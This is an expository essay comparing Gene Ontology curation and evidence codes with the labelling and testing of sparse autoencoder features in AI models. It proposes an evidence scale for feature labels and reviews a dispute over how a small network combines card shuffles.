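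The same rule lets one search find a gene in several species even if its names differ. The yeast gene *RAD51* makes a protein that helps repair DNA when both strands break. The mouse version is *Rad51*, but the fly version is *spindle A*, a name unrelated to repair. FlyBase (2026) describes how the fly protein finds a matching stretch of DNA and swaps strands with it.

BioGRID, a database of genes and proteins, lists 14 process terms for the fly gene *spindle A*, including "double-strand break repair via synthesis-dependent strand annealing". SGD's *RAD51 / YER095W Overview* mentions mitochondrial double-strand break repair for the yeast gene. Both are kinds of double-strand break repair, which is a kind of DNA repair. Mouse curators use terms from the same family for *Rad51*. A search for "DNA repair" includes every term below it, so it returns all three genes. The fly gene's synonyms include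 "DmRAD51", but a synonym helps only someone who already knows the name.

### Gametogenesis in animals and plants

A vocabulary shared across species has to work for organisms its authors weren't thinking about. Before the *Arabidopsis* database joined in 2001, the Gene Ontology had one term for the formation of gametes, such as eggs and sperm. It was "gametogenesis", defined as the "generation, maintenance, and proliferation of gametes". The curators had animals in mind and hadn't specified what a gamete was.

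Plant biologists used the same word for the development of a gametophyte, a stage in a plant's life, such as a pollen grain, that has one set of chromosomes instead of two and produces the gametes. If curators had used the word in that sense to annotate plant genes, a search for genes that make eggs and sperm would also have returned genes that make pollen grains, and users might have inferred a shared role that didn't exist.

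Leonelli and Ankeny report that at least three curators worked on the problem and discussed it at length. The curators rewrote the definition of "gametogenesis" to specify that a gamete is a reproductive cell with a single set of chromosomes, removed "proliferation" from it, and added a new term, "gametophyte development", for the plant process. A few years later they renamed the original term "gamete generation" and kept "gametogenesis" as a related synonym, so people who searched for the old word could still find the term.

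Leonelli and Ankeny conclude that these changes altered how animal biologists themselves talked about gametogenesis. They don't measure this, for example by comparing papers from before and after 2001, so the effect is plausible but not established.

### Agreeing too early

Leonelli and Ankeny regard choosing terms as a scientific judgement, and the gametogenesis case supports this view. The curators had to decide whether plants and animals were doing the same thing, which they couldn't settle just by changing the wording. Such decisions also spread to other researchers, as when the journal *Plant Physiology* required authors to submit their data to the *Arabidopsis* database, annotated with the curators' terms. Leonelli and Ankeny describe databases as "imposing epistemic agreement" about how to represent living things.

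However, biologists can agree on a definition too early. The Gene Ontology used to define "cytoskeleton", a cell's internal framework, as a feature of eukaryotic cells (those with a nucleus), as many textbooks did. Curators had no correct way to apply the term to bacterial proteins until they deleted the word "eukaryotic". They had also defined the conoid, a structure in certain parasites, as a set of coiled microtubules, which was the leading hypothesis at the time. Later research found that the conoid is made of the same material as microtubules, but arranged very differently.

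Curators corrected both definitions, which is a fair reply to the objection. But Leonelli and colleagues, four of whom worked on the ontology, chose these examples, so the examples include only mistakes that somebody noticed. They don't show how often a definition has discouraged research or how long a typical error lasts.

Corrections also take a lot of work. Aleksander and colleagues report that curators added 768 terms and retired 4,173 in about three years. To retire the group of terms for binding to the proteins that package DNA, they had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. Because such changes can affect an analysis, users should cite the release they used. The vocabulary has continued to shrink, and Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026), a notice about the June release, lists 38,263 terms.

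### Searching free-text labels

Feature labels have no definitions, synonyms or links to broader terms, so a plain word search can miss a relevant feature for several reasons, as these labels from Neuronpedia show.

| Search | Label it misses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| photography | "details about camera lenses and lens elements" | The label uses other words for the subject |
| places | "cities" | The label is narrower than the search |
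| numbers | "say 8" | The label gives one number, not the category |
| epilepsy | "ict" | The label gives a spelling, not a meaning |

Two of these features have had other labels. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, compares an older labelling method with a new one on transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B. The older method labelled the "say 8" feature "citation numbers", which a search for "numbers" would have found. The older label for the "cities" feature mixed locations, political words and code. Whether a search finds a feature can therefore depend on when somebody last labelled it.

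Searching by meaning helps with some of these cases. Software converts the query and every label into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks the labels by cosine similarity to the query. Neuronpedia offers this kind of search, and "photography" would probably put the camera-lens label near the top. "Epilepsy" would still be unlikely to find "ict", because the label contains too little information. A ranked list also has no clear cutoff between matches and non-matches, so users can't tell whether they have found every relevant feature. The stem-cell search in FlyBase, by contrast, returned a definite set of 746 genes.

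A ranked list is enough for someone who needs one good feature. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that searched the feature descriptions for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, for a feature related to the alpha helix, a coiled shape common in proteins. When the system activated the feature it found, the predicted helix content of the resulting proteins rose from 43.8% to 56.6%. Activating a random feature gave 43.2%. But a researcher who wanted to know how many of Evo 2's features concern protein structure would need a more complete search.

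Users can also find features without relying on labels by entering a sentence on Neuronpedia and looking at which features are active. This works well if they can think of the right sentences.

### Labels for a model trained only on Python

Labelling methods can fail in the same way as the first definition of gametogenesis, by working only for the cases their designers had in mind. OpenAI trained a small model only on Python code, with most of its connections set to zero to make it easier to study. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that existing labelling methods gave its neurons unhelpful descriptions such as "snippets of code". Because all the text was code, this description was accurate, but it fitted every neuron in the model.

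One way to measure how much a label helps is to count how many times it halves the number of candidates. If it fits *n* of *N* neurons, that number is

$$I=\log_2\frac{N}{n}$$

Suppose a model has 8,192 neurons. We can measure how much a label narrows the search by dividing that total by the number of neurons the label fits and taking log₂ of the result. A label that fits every neuron scores log₂ 1 = 0 because it doesn't narrow the search, while one that fits only eight scores log₂ 1,024 = 10. "Snippets of code" could still be useful for a general language model, where perhaps one neuron in 16 responds to code, because it would then score 4. Whether a label is too generic therefore depends on what else is in the catalogue. Biologists have broad terms too, and Aleksander and colleagues exclude direct annotations to "protein binding" from their count of experimentally supported annotations.

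Lin and colleagues wrote a new labelling prompt for Python, which gave more specific labels such as "for loop and its iterable" (the iterable is the collection the loop goes through). They also replaced or removed words in the sample code that the model had never learned, because these had made the top examples hard to interpret. They don't report how much each change contributed to the improvement.

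Specialised prompts make labels more useful within one model but can make them harder to compare across models. To match the loop neuron with a feature in Gemma, a researcher would still need a term that both catalogues used in the same sense.

### Taxonomies for papers

Wang and colleagues have built something closer to an ontology, though it classifies papers instead of features. Their database covers about 13,000 papers and blog posts on the inner workings of AI models. They found that word searches missed related studies that used different terms, while searches by meaning could return papers on the right topic that contained little about mechanisms. They therefore classified each document by its object of study, the setting in which the model is used, and the method of analysis. The methods fall into eleven families, such as probing, circuit discovery and feature dictionary learning.

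These three classifications resemble the Gene Ontology's branches because each covers a different aspect of the same item. A language model read the documents and assigned the categories. Wang and colleagues then merged synonyms and left a field empty if the text was ambiguous or didn't support an answer. Three people checked 100 records and found them more than 90% accurate.

The system also searches by word and by meaning, combines these results with those from the categories, and follows links from each paper to related ones. A feature catalogue could do the same, so users could have a shared vocabulary without losing free-text search.

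Somebody would first have to write the shared vocabulary for features. Language models could draft the terms, as they already draft labels, but biologists have found reason for caution. Aleksander and colleagues report that in one evaluation, language models wrote some definitions that were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. They are now testing a newer system that combines a language model with software for checking changes.

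### One feature as a structured record

The labels "cities" and "say 8" also mix up what makes a feature active with what it does. A model chooses its next token by giving every possible token a score, called a logit. A feature with direction $d$ and strength $f$ directly changes the score of token $t$ by roughly

$$\Delta_t=f\,(u_t\cdot d)$$

where $u_t$ is the list of weights that the model uses to score that token. Neuronpedia lists the tokens whose scores rise most. Lin's newer method shows this list to the labelling model, along with the tokens that come immediately after the feature's strongest activations. The older method used mainly the passages that activated the feature.

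With separate fields, the two features look quite different.

| Field | Feature 5943, layer 21 | Feature 14110, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Active on | Locations, political words and code (older label) | Citation numbers (older label) |
| Token that follows in those passages | Not reported | "8" |
| Tokens it directly promotes | Names of cities | Tokens unrelated to the number 8 |
| Effect of switching it off | Not reported | Not reported |
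| Current label | "cities" | "say 8" |

The label "Cities" describes what feature 5943 does to the output. The feature may not be active mainly on city names, since the older method found a much more mixed set of inputs. The label "Say 8", for feature 14110, is based on the text that came next, although it also sounds like an effect on the output. The tokens that this feature directly promotes are unrelated to 8. It might still make "8" more likely through its influence on later layers, which the formula ignores. Researchers could test that by switching the feature off. Lin also warns that the newer method may miss subtle patterns that extend over longer passages, although he hadn't found an example.

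Curators could fill the first three fields with terms from a shared vocabulary. If "city" had an "is a" link to "place", a search for features that promote place names would find feature 5943. Users would have to read the broader term as "at least some place names", just as "kinase activity" means at least one kind of kinase activity.

These links could also help researchers find absorption, as in the Gemma 2 2B example, where a separate feature was active on "short" instead of the feature for words starting with S. If the vocabulary listed "short" as a word starting with S, a search for words starting with S would return both features. It would also return features for many other such words, and researchers would have to test which ones affected spelling.

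### Whether human concepts fit a network

Leonelli and colleagues explain that Gene Ontology terms are supposed to refer to real biological entities and processes. If the terms in a feature vocabulary were meant to name what a network represents, the vocabulary would need a similar assumption, but researchers disagree about whether networks use concepts that people would recognise.

There are good reasons to think that models' features often match human concepts. Language models learn from human-written text, and they probably predict it better if they track many of the distinctions people make. Evo 2 is perhaps stronger evidence, because it learned from DNA sequences instead of sentences about biology, yet it has a feature that matches the alpha helix well enough to change the proteins it designs. A catalogue also needs descriptions that people can understand.

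However, a language model will produce a readable phrase for almost any set of passages, so millions of readable labels are weak evidence that the concepts fit. As described earlier, SAEs with partly random weights scored nearly as well on interpretability as fully trained ones. Some units also don't match any single familiar concept. Lin and colleagues found a neuron in the Python model that activated most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted".

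A database can give a neuron with two roles a term for each, as biologists do with genes. The terms for the fly gene *spindle A* include DNA repair and the layout of the egg, which seem to have little in common. Geneticists later found that unrepaired DNA breaks trigger a safety check that disrupts the egg's development. Recording both roles gave them something to explain, and they didn't need a word for the combination. But this works only if people already have a concept for each role, and they may lack one for some of a network's roles.

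Researchers can also describe a unit with a program. Lin and colleagues point to Weightpedia, a project by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim on individual connections in the Python model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim aim to write a search pattern or short Python function that correctly predicts when a connection matters. Researchers can test such a description on new text without agreeing on a name. This approach suits Python, which has strict grammar, but a function that recognises photography would be much harder to write. A long function might also predict well without helping anyone understand the unit.

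Human words are most reliable in the database fields that describe text, because people wrote the passages and can read the tokens. A separate field could record the concept that a feature stands for, and curators would leave it empty until somebody had tested the interpretation.

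## Recording the evidence behind a label

If a database leaves a feature's concept blank until somebody has tested the interpretation, it also has to record the test. Otherwise, readers can't tell a well-tested label from a first guess. Gene Ontology curators give each annotation a short evidence code that identifies the kind of evidence behind it. Machine-written feature labels rarely come with anything similar, although researchers have developed several ways to test them.

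### Evidence codes in the Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* lists more than twenty codes. These four cover very different kinds of evidence.

| Code | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IDA, direct assay | An experiment on the gene's product itself | Researchers stain a protein with a fluorescent antibody and see it in the mitochondrion |
| IMP, mutant phenotype | What goes wrong in a mutant | Flies without a working copy of a gene can't repair broken DNA |
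| ISS, sequence similarity | A close match to a gene that researchers have already studied | A mouse protein gets the term "estrogen receptor activity" from its human counterpart |
| IEA, electronic annotation | Software assigns the term, and nobody reviews that entry | A protein's sequence matches the pattern of a known family, so it gets the family's term |

The oestrogen example comes from *An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA* (Camon, Barrell and colleagues, 2005). The mouse entry also records which human protein the term was copied from, so a curator can find the copy if the human annotation turns out to be wrong.

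Users filter annotations by these codes. The Alliance of Genome Resources' *Evidence codes*, a help page from a group of model-organism databases, recommends this use. A biologist who wants only genes with laboratory evidence for DNA repair can keep the experimental codes and drop the rest. One who studies an obscure beetle may have to keep the electronic annotations because there are no others. The choice greatly affects how many annotations remain. By an older count in *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation*, curators had made only 1.1 million of 126 million annotations by hand.

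Filtering by evidence code can also stop people from copying labels that were themselves copied. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (Jones, Brown and Baumann, 2007) mentions that one European annotation team won't base a new similarity annotation on an existing one coded ISS or IEA.

An evidence code describes the kind of evidence but not its quality, so a careful assay and a careless one both get IDA (Inferred from Direct Assay). An older wiki version of the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* warns users about this. If a paper supports a term with two kinds of evidence, curators can make two entries with different codes.

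The *Arabidopsis* database went further and ranked types of evidence by reliability, placing experiments above computation. Leonelli and Ankeny argue that such a ranking steers research, because scientists who want others to build on their data will try to produce the kind that ranks highest. Curators replied that they had only written down what most biologists already believed. Both could be right, since a written ranking can strengthen a preference that people already have. Leonelli and Ankeny don't measure whether anyone changed an experiment because of the ranking.

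### What audits of annotations found

Curators often choose different terms for the same paper. Camon and colleagues had three curators each give ten papers they had already annotated to a colleague, who annotated them again without seeing the original terms. The two curators chose the same term 39% of the time. In 19% of cases one term was a broader or narrower version of the other, and in 43% the terms were not related in this way.

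Most of the disagreement seems to have come from omissions. When the three curators reviewed all the terms together, they judged 94% of them correct, but found that a curator typically recorded only 72% of the valid terms in a paper. They were reviewing their own work, so the 94% may be too high. Two different labels for one feature can also both be accurate, as may be the case with "ict" and the longer label about seizure vocabulary, so disagreement between labelling models is weak evidence that either is wrong.

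Camon and colleagues also checked software-assigned terms for 44 proteins and found that 91–100% were correct, depending on the method. Accuracy was high because curators had already manually chosen a fairly general term for each protein family. Nobody has done the equivalent work for feature labels.

Jones and colleagues estimated error rates without checking individual annotations. They looked for pairs of similar sequences and measured what share of one sequence's terms also appeared on the other. They then replaced some terms with deliberate errors, at rates from 2% to 40%, to find out how quickly the agreement fell. For annotations that didn't rely on sequence similarity, agreement started at 0.758 and fell by about 0.007 for each percentage point of added error. Jones and colleagues estimated that a database without errors would reach between 0.851 and 0.882. Taking the higher figure,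 the existing error rate is

$$\frac{0.882-0.758}{0.706}\approx 0.18$$

or 18%, and the lower figure gives 13%. The same method gave 49% for annotations based on sequence similarity, and 28–30% for all curated annotations together.

These rates depend heavily on the guess about an error-free database. One version assumes that a respected set of annotations contains no mistakes. People who checked entries directly found far fewer errors. *Curation accuracy of model organism databases* reports 8 errors among 358 facts in the *E. coli* database and 13 among 275 in a yeast database. Curators then rechecked these errors and found that some were the checkers' own mistakes. The modelled rates may therefore be too high, though the studies covered different data. The gap between similarity and other evidence is probably more reliable than either figure.

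In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked whether 7,255 protein sequences in four databases had the patterns and key chemical parts that their named functions require. They chose 37 families of enzymes that biochemists understood well. Swiss-Prot, which curators maintain by hand, had almost no errors for most families. In the other three, which rely mainly on software, average error rates ranged from a few per cent to over 60%, depending on the group of enzymes. These enzymes are unusually easy to confuse with their relatives, so the rates don't apply to proteins in general.

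The problem grew over time. In one of the databases, almost none of the sequences submitted for these families in 1993 were labeled with the wrong function, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Copying probably contributed. One protein had the name of the enzyme mandelate racemase, although its sequence fits a different enzyme, and eleven very similar sequences had the same wrong name. But Schnoes and colleagues couldn't trace the copying, because the entries didn't record the sources of their names. When the researchers later rechecked 111 wrong entries, submitters had corrected only three.

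Errors are easier to fix when people know their source. After *Exploring inconsistencies in genome-wide protein function annotations* identified suspicious Gene Ontology entries, the original annotators traced them to a small part of one analysis from 2001–02 and reported that the errors had since been corrected.

### How a model writes and tests a label

A feature's label is usually a language model's guess at what a set of passages that activate the feature have in common. Those passages are often the ones that activate it most strongly, so the label needs testing on other text.

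OpenAI researchers introduced one such test, simulation, in 2023. A second model reads the label and predicts how active the unit will be on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains that the score came from only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random.

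Detection is simpler and cheaper. A judge, usually another language model, reads the label and a mixture of passages, and decides which ones activate the feature. Researchers set up this test in different ways:

- In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), the judge sees five active passages and five random ones. One model, GPT-4o-mini, both writes the labels and judges them, so it may misread a label in the same way both times.
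- *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones. A harder version uses inactive passages on which a similar feature is active. Two models from different companies test each other's labels.
- In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), there are 20 active passages, 10 with no activation and 10 near misses, on which the feature is active but below a threshold. As a control, the judge also tests each feature with another feature's label.

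A detection score of 0.9 is much easier to get on random passages than on near misses, so users can learn very little from a score without knowing its test set.

Intervention tests how the feature affects the output. A researcher might strengthen the camera-lens feature while the model continues an unrelated sentence, then check whether the new text fits the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five scoring methods, including one based on this idea, and found that that one could explain features that existing methods missed.

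Many labels have no score because testing a label takes more resources than writing one. Lin and Chanin therefore tried natural language autoencoders as a less demanding test. Their most successful version measures how similar a label is to the last paragraph of the autoencoder's description of the feature. Lin and Chanin call this method "extremely hacky". It also compares two machine-written descriptions without checking either against new text.

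### One Neuronpedia record, line by line

Feature 26009 belongs to an SAE for layer 1 of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Its page on Neuronpedia has these entries.

| Entry | Meaning | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "terms and acronyms related to research funding" | The label | A score, or any passage that fits it |
| oai_token-act-pair | The labelling method, which gives a model tokens paired with their activations | The prompt and the passages |
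| gpt-4o-mini | The model that wrote the label | Its version and the date |
| Triggered by @bot | An account called @bot requested the label | Whether a person ever reviewed it |
| 32,768 prompts, 128 tokens each | The text sample behind the page, about 4.2 million tokens | Whether the labelling passages came from this sample |
| Activations Density 0.083% | How often the feature is active | Whether this is a share of tokens or of passages |
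| No Known Activations | The page has no active passages to display | The reason |

The last two entries are inconsistent. If the density refers to tokens, the feature should be active on about 3,500 of them, yet the page displays none. The page may be faulty, or the stored data may be incomplete. Either way, a reader can't do the simplest check, which is to read some passages and see whether they are about research funding.

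The page also lists the tokens that the feature most directly promotes, including "ISE", "WN", "IVER" and "KO". Seven of the top ten are fragments in capital letters, which might suit a feature for acronyms, but none of the ten is obviously connected with funding. The label could still describe the feature's inputs correctly.

By contrast, the page documents the SAE well, listing its training dataset, number of features, measuring point and activation function. A reader could use these details to load the SAE and test the label, but couldn't repeat the original labelling because they wouldn't know what input gpt-4o-mini was given.

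### How a good score can hide false matches

In an early audit, Huang and colleagues tested some of the labels that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had a model list 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the examples its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the examples that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

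Much of this is due to the test passages. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001", half of the label is wrong. The label can still get a perfect score, because five random passages are unlikely to include "2001". These results are for single neurons labelled with a 2023 method, and newer labels for SAE features may be better. But many detection tests still rely on a few random inactive passages.

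The choice of score matters too. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that is active on pictures of cats and dogs. A score that checks only whether the label covers every picture that activates the unit can give full marks to "animal". A score that checks only whether every picture that fits the label activates the unit can give full marks to "dog". They tested 18 scoring methods by randomly removing correct matches or adding false ones, which should lower a label's score. Only five methods passed both tests, including the F1 score. Balanced accuracy, a common choice for detection tests, failed at least one.

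Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the active passages that the judge gets right and the inactive ones that it gets right. Suppose a label lets the judge get 90% of each right. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9, which looks good. Now suppose that in ordinary text the feature is active on one passage in a thousand, and the judge reads 100,000 passages. It correctly picks out 90 of the 100 active ones, but also 10% of the 99,900 inactive ones, or 9,990. The share of its choices that are true cases is

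$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}990}\approx 0.9\%$$

More than 99% of the passages that the label picks out don't activate the feature. Real labels may do better than this, since a judge can easily see that most random passages have nothing to do with camera lenses, but a small test can't establish how much better. For at least half of the passages it picks out to be correct, the judge can be wrong on no more than about 0.09% of inactive passages. A judge that makes no mistakes on 20 inactive passages could still plausibly have an error rate of 14%. To rule out a rate above 0.09% with 95% confidence, it would have to make no mistakes on about 3,300 inactive passages.

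A label's accuracy in ordinary text therefore depends on how often the feature is active, so the missing unit on feature 26009's page matters. If 0.083% is a share of tokens, the active tokens could be concentrated in about 28 of the 32,768 passages or spread over nearly 3,500. If predictions based on the label are right for 90% of passages where the feature is active and 90% of those where it is inactive, then of the passages predicted to be active, under 1% would actually be active in the first case and about 52% in the second.

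### Missed cases, shared labels and effects on the output

Besides producing false matches, labels can suggest that a feature responds to cases it misses. Tian and colleagues tested features' sensitivity on newly written passages and found only a weak correlation (0.24) between how reliably a feature responded to the passages and how well its label scored. They left labels out of the test because, in early trials, including them made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They suspected that the labels were sometimes too general. Software that annotates proteins tends to make the opposite mistake. Of the errors that Schnoes and colleagues classified, 85% assigned a function more specific than the evidence supported.

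An accurate label can also fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They labelled 101 features "plural nouns", though their notes distinguish some of them, for example as active in algebra or in scientific writing. The rate of shared labels would probably be lower in a random sample, because many of these features concern the same few points of grammar.

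McCann points out that detection tests don't penalise shared labels. If two features are active on the same passages, "plural nouns" scores equally well for both. He proposes testing a label on pairs of passages, one activating only the labelled feature and the other only a similar feature. This would take roughly 32 times as many calls to the judge as an ordinary detection test. It may not be worth doing for every entry, since layer and number already identify each feature in a database. The test matters more when a researcher uses a label to argue that one particular feature does something.

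Labels based on inputs may also give little information about a feature's effect on the output. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat output-based descriptions as a separate kind of hypothesis. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write such descriptions without example passages, by calculating from the weights which tokens a feature promotes. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and similar words. When Liu and Deng switched off features of this kind, the score of the top promoted token changed more than it did for a matched comparison feature in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

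This method works for only some features. By Liu and Deng's thresholds, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the earliest layers have almost no such features, and the features there are easier to describe by the tokens that activate them. A database with separate fields for inputs and outputs would therefore have one of the two empty for many features.

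Researchers can't safely fill in the output field from evidence about inputs. Guo and colleagues tried to predict whether switching off a feature would make a model's answer more or less likely. Predictions based on how the feature's activity varied with the answer got the direction right in only 17–35% of cases where switching it off had an effect. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, were right in 91–97%.

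The hardest test of a label is to look for texts that would prove it wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which some researchers had taken as a sign that they represent reasoning. Inserting a few of the words or short phrases most strongly associated with each feature into text without any reasoning was enough to activate 45–90% of the features, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. A feature that responds to "wait", for example, will be active on much reasoning without representing it.

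For features that passed this test, Ma and colleagues had a language model write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. No feature met all their criteria for a reasoning feature. This doesn't mean that most labels would fail, because the criteria are strict and reasoning is far more abstract than camera lenses. But a detection test with random passages would have missed the problem, because few random passages contain words typical of reasoning without the reasoning itself.

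### A short evidence scale for labels

The following scale is the author's synthesis, not a published standard. It borrows the idea of short codes from the Gene Ontology.

| Code | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| U, untested | Somebody wrote a label from active passages, and the record contains no test | A suggestion for further work |
| P, predictive | A judge used the label to tell new active passages from random inactive ones | The feature tends to be active on this kind of text |
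| C, challenged | The label also held up on near misses, passages that activate similar features, and deliberate counterexamples | The feature responds to this property and not to a close alternative |
| E, effect | Changing the feature altered the output in the way the label predicts, and changing a comparison feature did not | What the feature can do to the output |

Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, grade evidence for feature descriptions in much the same way as U, P and C. They assess interventions separately, because these support a different claim. A feature can have E without P or C. Even E is limited, because changing a feature may affect the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

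Besides the letter, each entry should give the date, the models that wrote and judged the label, the number and kind of passages, the result, and how often the feature is active in ordinary text. It should also record failed tests, so that nobody has to rediscover the same problem. Storing all this would take little extra work, since most of it already exists when a program runs the test, but deciding who checks it is harder.

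Feature 26009 gets a U. To reach P, somebody would have to run the SAE on new text, collect passages that activate the feature, and see whether a judge can recognise them from the label. To reach C, the tester could compare funding acronyms such as NSF and NIH with others such as NASA and FBI, and add acronym-free sentences about grants. If the feature were active on all the acronyms and none of the acronym-free sentences, "acronyms" would be a better label. An E would need a prediction about the output, which the current label doesn't provide.

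The alpha-helix feature in Evo 2 would get an E, because activating it raised the predicted helix content of the resulting proteins but activating a random feature did not. The "reasoning" features that Ma and colleagues tested would have a failed C on their records, even if they also had a P.

A scale like this could also change what researchers test. Leonelli and Ankeny argue that evidence rankings do this in biology. If search results listed every label with a P first, researchers might run thousands of easy detection tests and few searches for counterexamples. A database could reduce this incentive by letting users filter labels by code instead of ranking them.

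## Reporting circuits so that studies can be compared

Two research groups studying the same network have more room to disagree about a circuit than about the label for a single feature, because a circuit is a claim about how multiple parts work together to produce a behaviour. Groups have already disagreed about a network so small that researchers could examine every neuron.

### Two explanations of one small network

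The network learns to combine shuffles of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120. The network receives two shuffles and is trained to identify that single equivalent. It has one hidden layer and gives each of the 120 possible answers a score. Mathematicians call this set of shuffles a group, and call combining two of them multiplication.

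*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concludes that the network multiplies matrices. Every shuffle can be assigned a matrix so that the product of two matrices is the matrix of the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation.

The idea is easier to picture for hours on a clock, where the matrices are rotations. Seven hours is a turn of 210° and eight hours a turn of 240°, which together leave the hand at 90°, or 3 o'clock. To score a possible answer, the network turns the hand back by that many hours and computes the matrix's trace, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. The trace of a rotation is twice the cosine of its angle. The right answer, 3, leaves no angle and scores 2, while 4 leaves 30° and scores about 1.73. If *a* and *b* are the two inputs, *c* is a possible answer and ρ is the representation, the general rule is

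$$\text{score}(c)=\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

The traces of two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the card network's scores. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the real scores with this approximation, the network's loss fell by 70%. The weights that encode each input used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, exactly as many as the two representations require.

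In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and concluded that its neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets. One coset contains all the shuffles that move the first card to last place.

One neuron checks whether two shuffles of five cards, done one after the other, move the first card to the end. The first shuffle moves the first card to some place, and the second moves the card in some place to the end. The first card ends up last only if those two places are the same. The neuron represents the five places by the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts one place's number from the other's. If the first shuffle moves the first card to second place and the second shuffle moves the card in fourth place to the end, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4. Because this isn't zero, the network can rule out every answer that puts the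 first card last. (ReLU turns negative results into zero, so the network also needs neurons with the signs reversed.) Twenty-five such checks, one for each card and final place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

The two methods produce very similar scores, which helps explain the disagreement. For the larger of the two representations, the trace is the number of cards that the possible answer and the right answer send to the same place, minus one. The right answer matches itself on all five cards and scores 4, and a wrong answer that matches it on two cards scores 1. A network that counts matches therefore ranks the answers in the same order as one that multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. They could replicate the rest, including the evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, only in the simplest case,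 where each matrix is 1 or −1.

### The third study

Stander and colleagues also tested their coset explanation by changing the trained networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53, which is like adding hours on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, this group has no smaller groups inside it, so the coset explanation can't apply.

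| Change | Accuracy on card shuffles (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's signal | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also reduced the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had cited this reduction as evidence against matrix multiplication, but it can't be specific to cosets if it also happens in networks without them. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it.

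Wu and colleagues found that the neurons have both properties that the earlier studies described. The matrices in these networks permute a small set of vectors. The main representation has five such vectors, which the matrices rearrange just as the shuffles rearrange the cards. A neuron that follows one vector is using a representation, and its signal is also constant on cosets. Neither earlier study had worked out how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

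The new account also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learn one representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. The more common one needs five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, one for each pair of vectors, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy without running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real one could differ from it. For 45 of 100 networks, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. For roughly half it guaranteed nothing, and many of these networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed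 nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues note that their calculation may have been too pessimistic.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites this dispute as a reason for common standards and calls the first two studies "incomparable" because of their methods. That word is too strong, since Stander and colleagues deliberately copied the earlier study's task and network. The harder problem was finding a test that only one of the explanations would pass.

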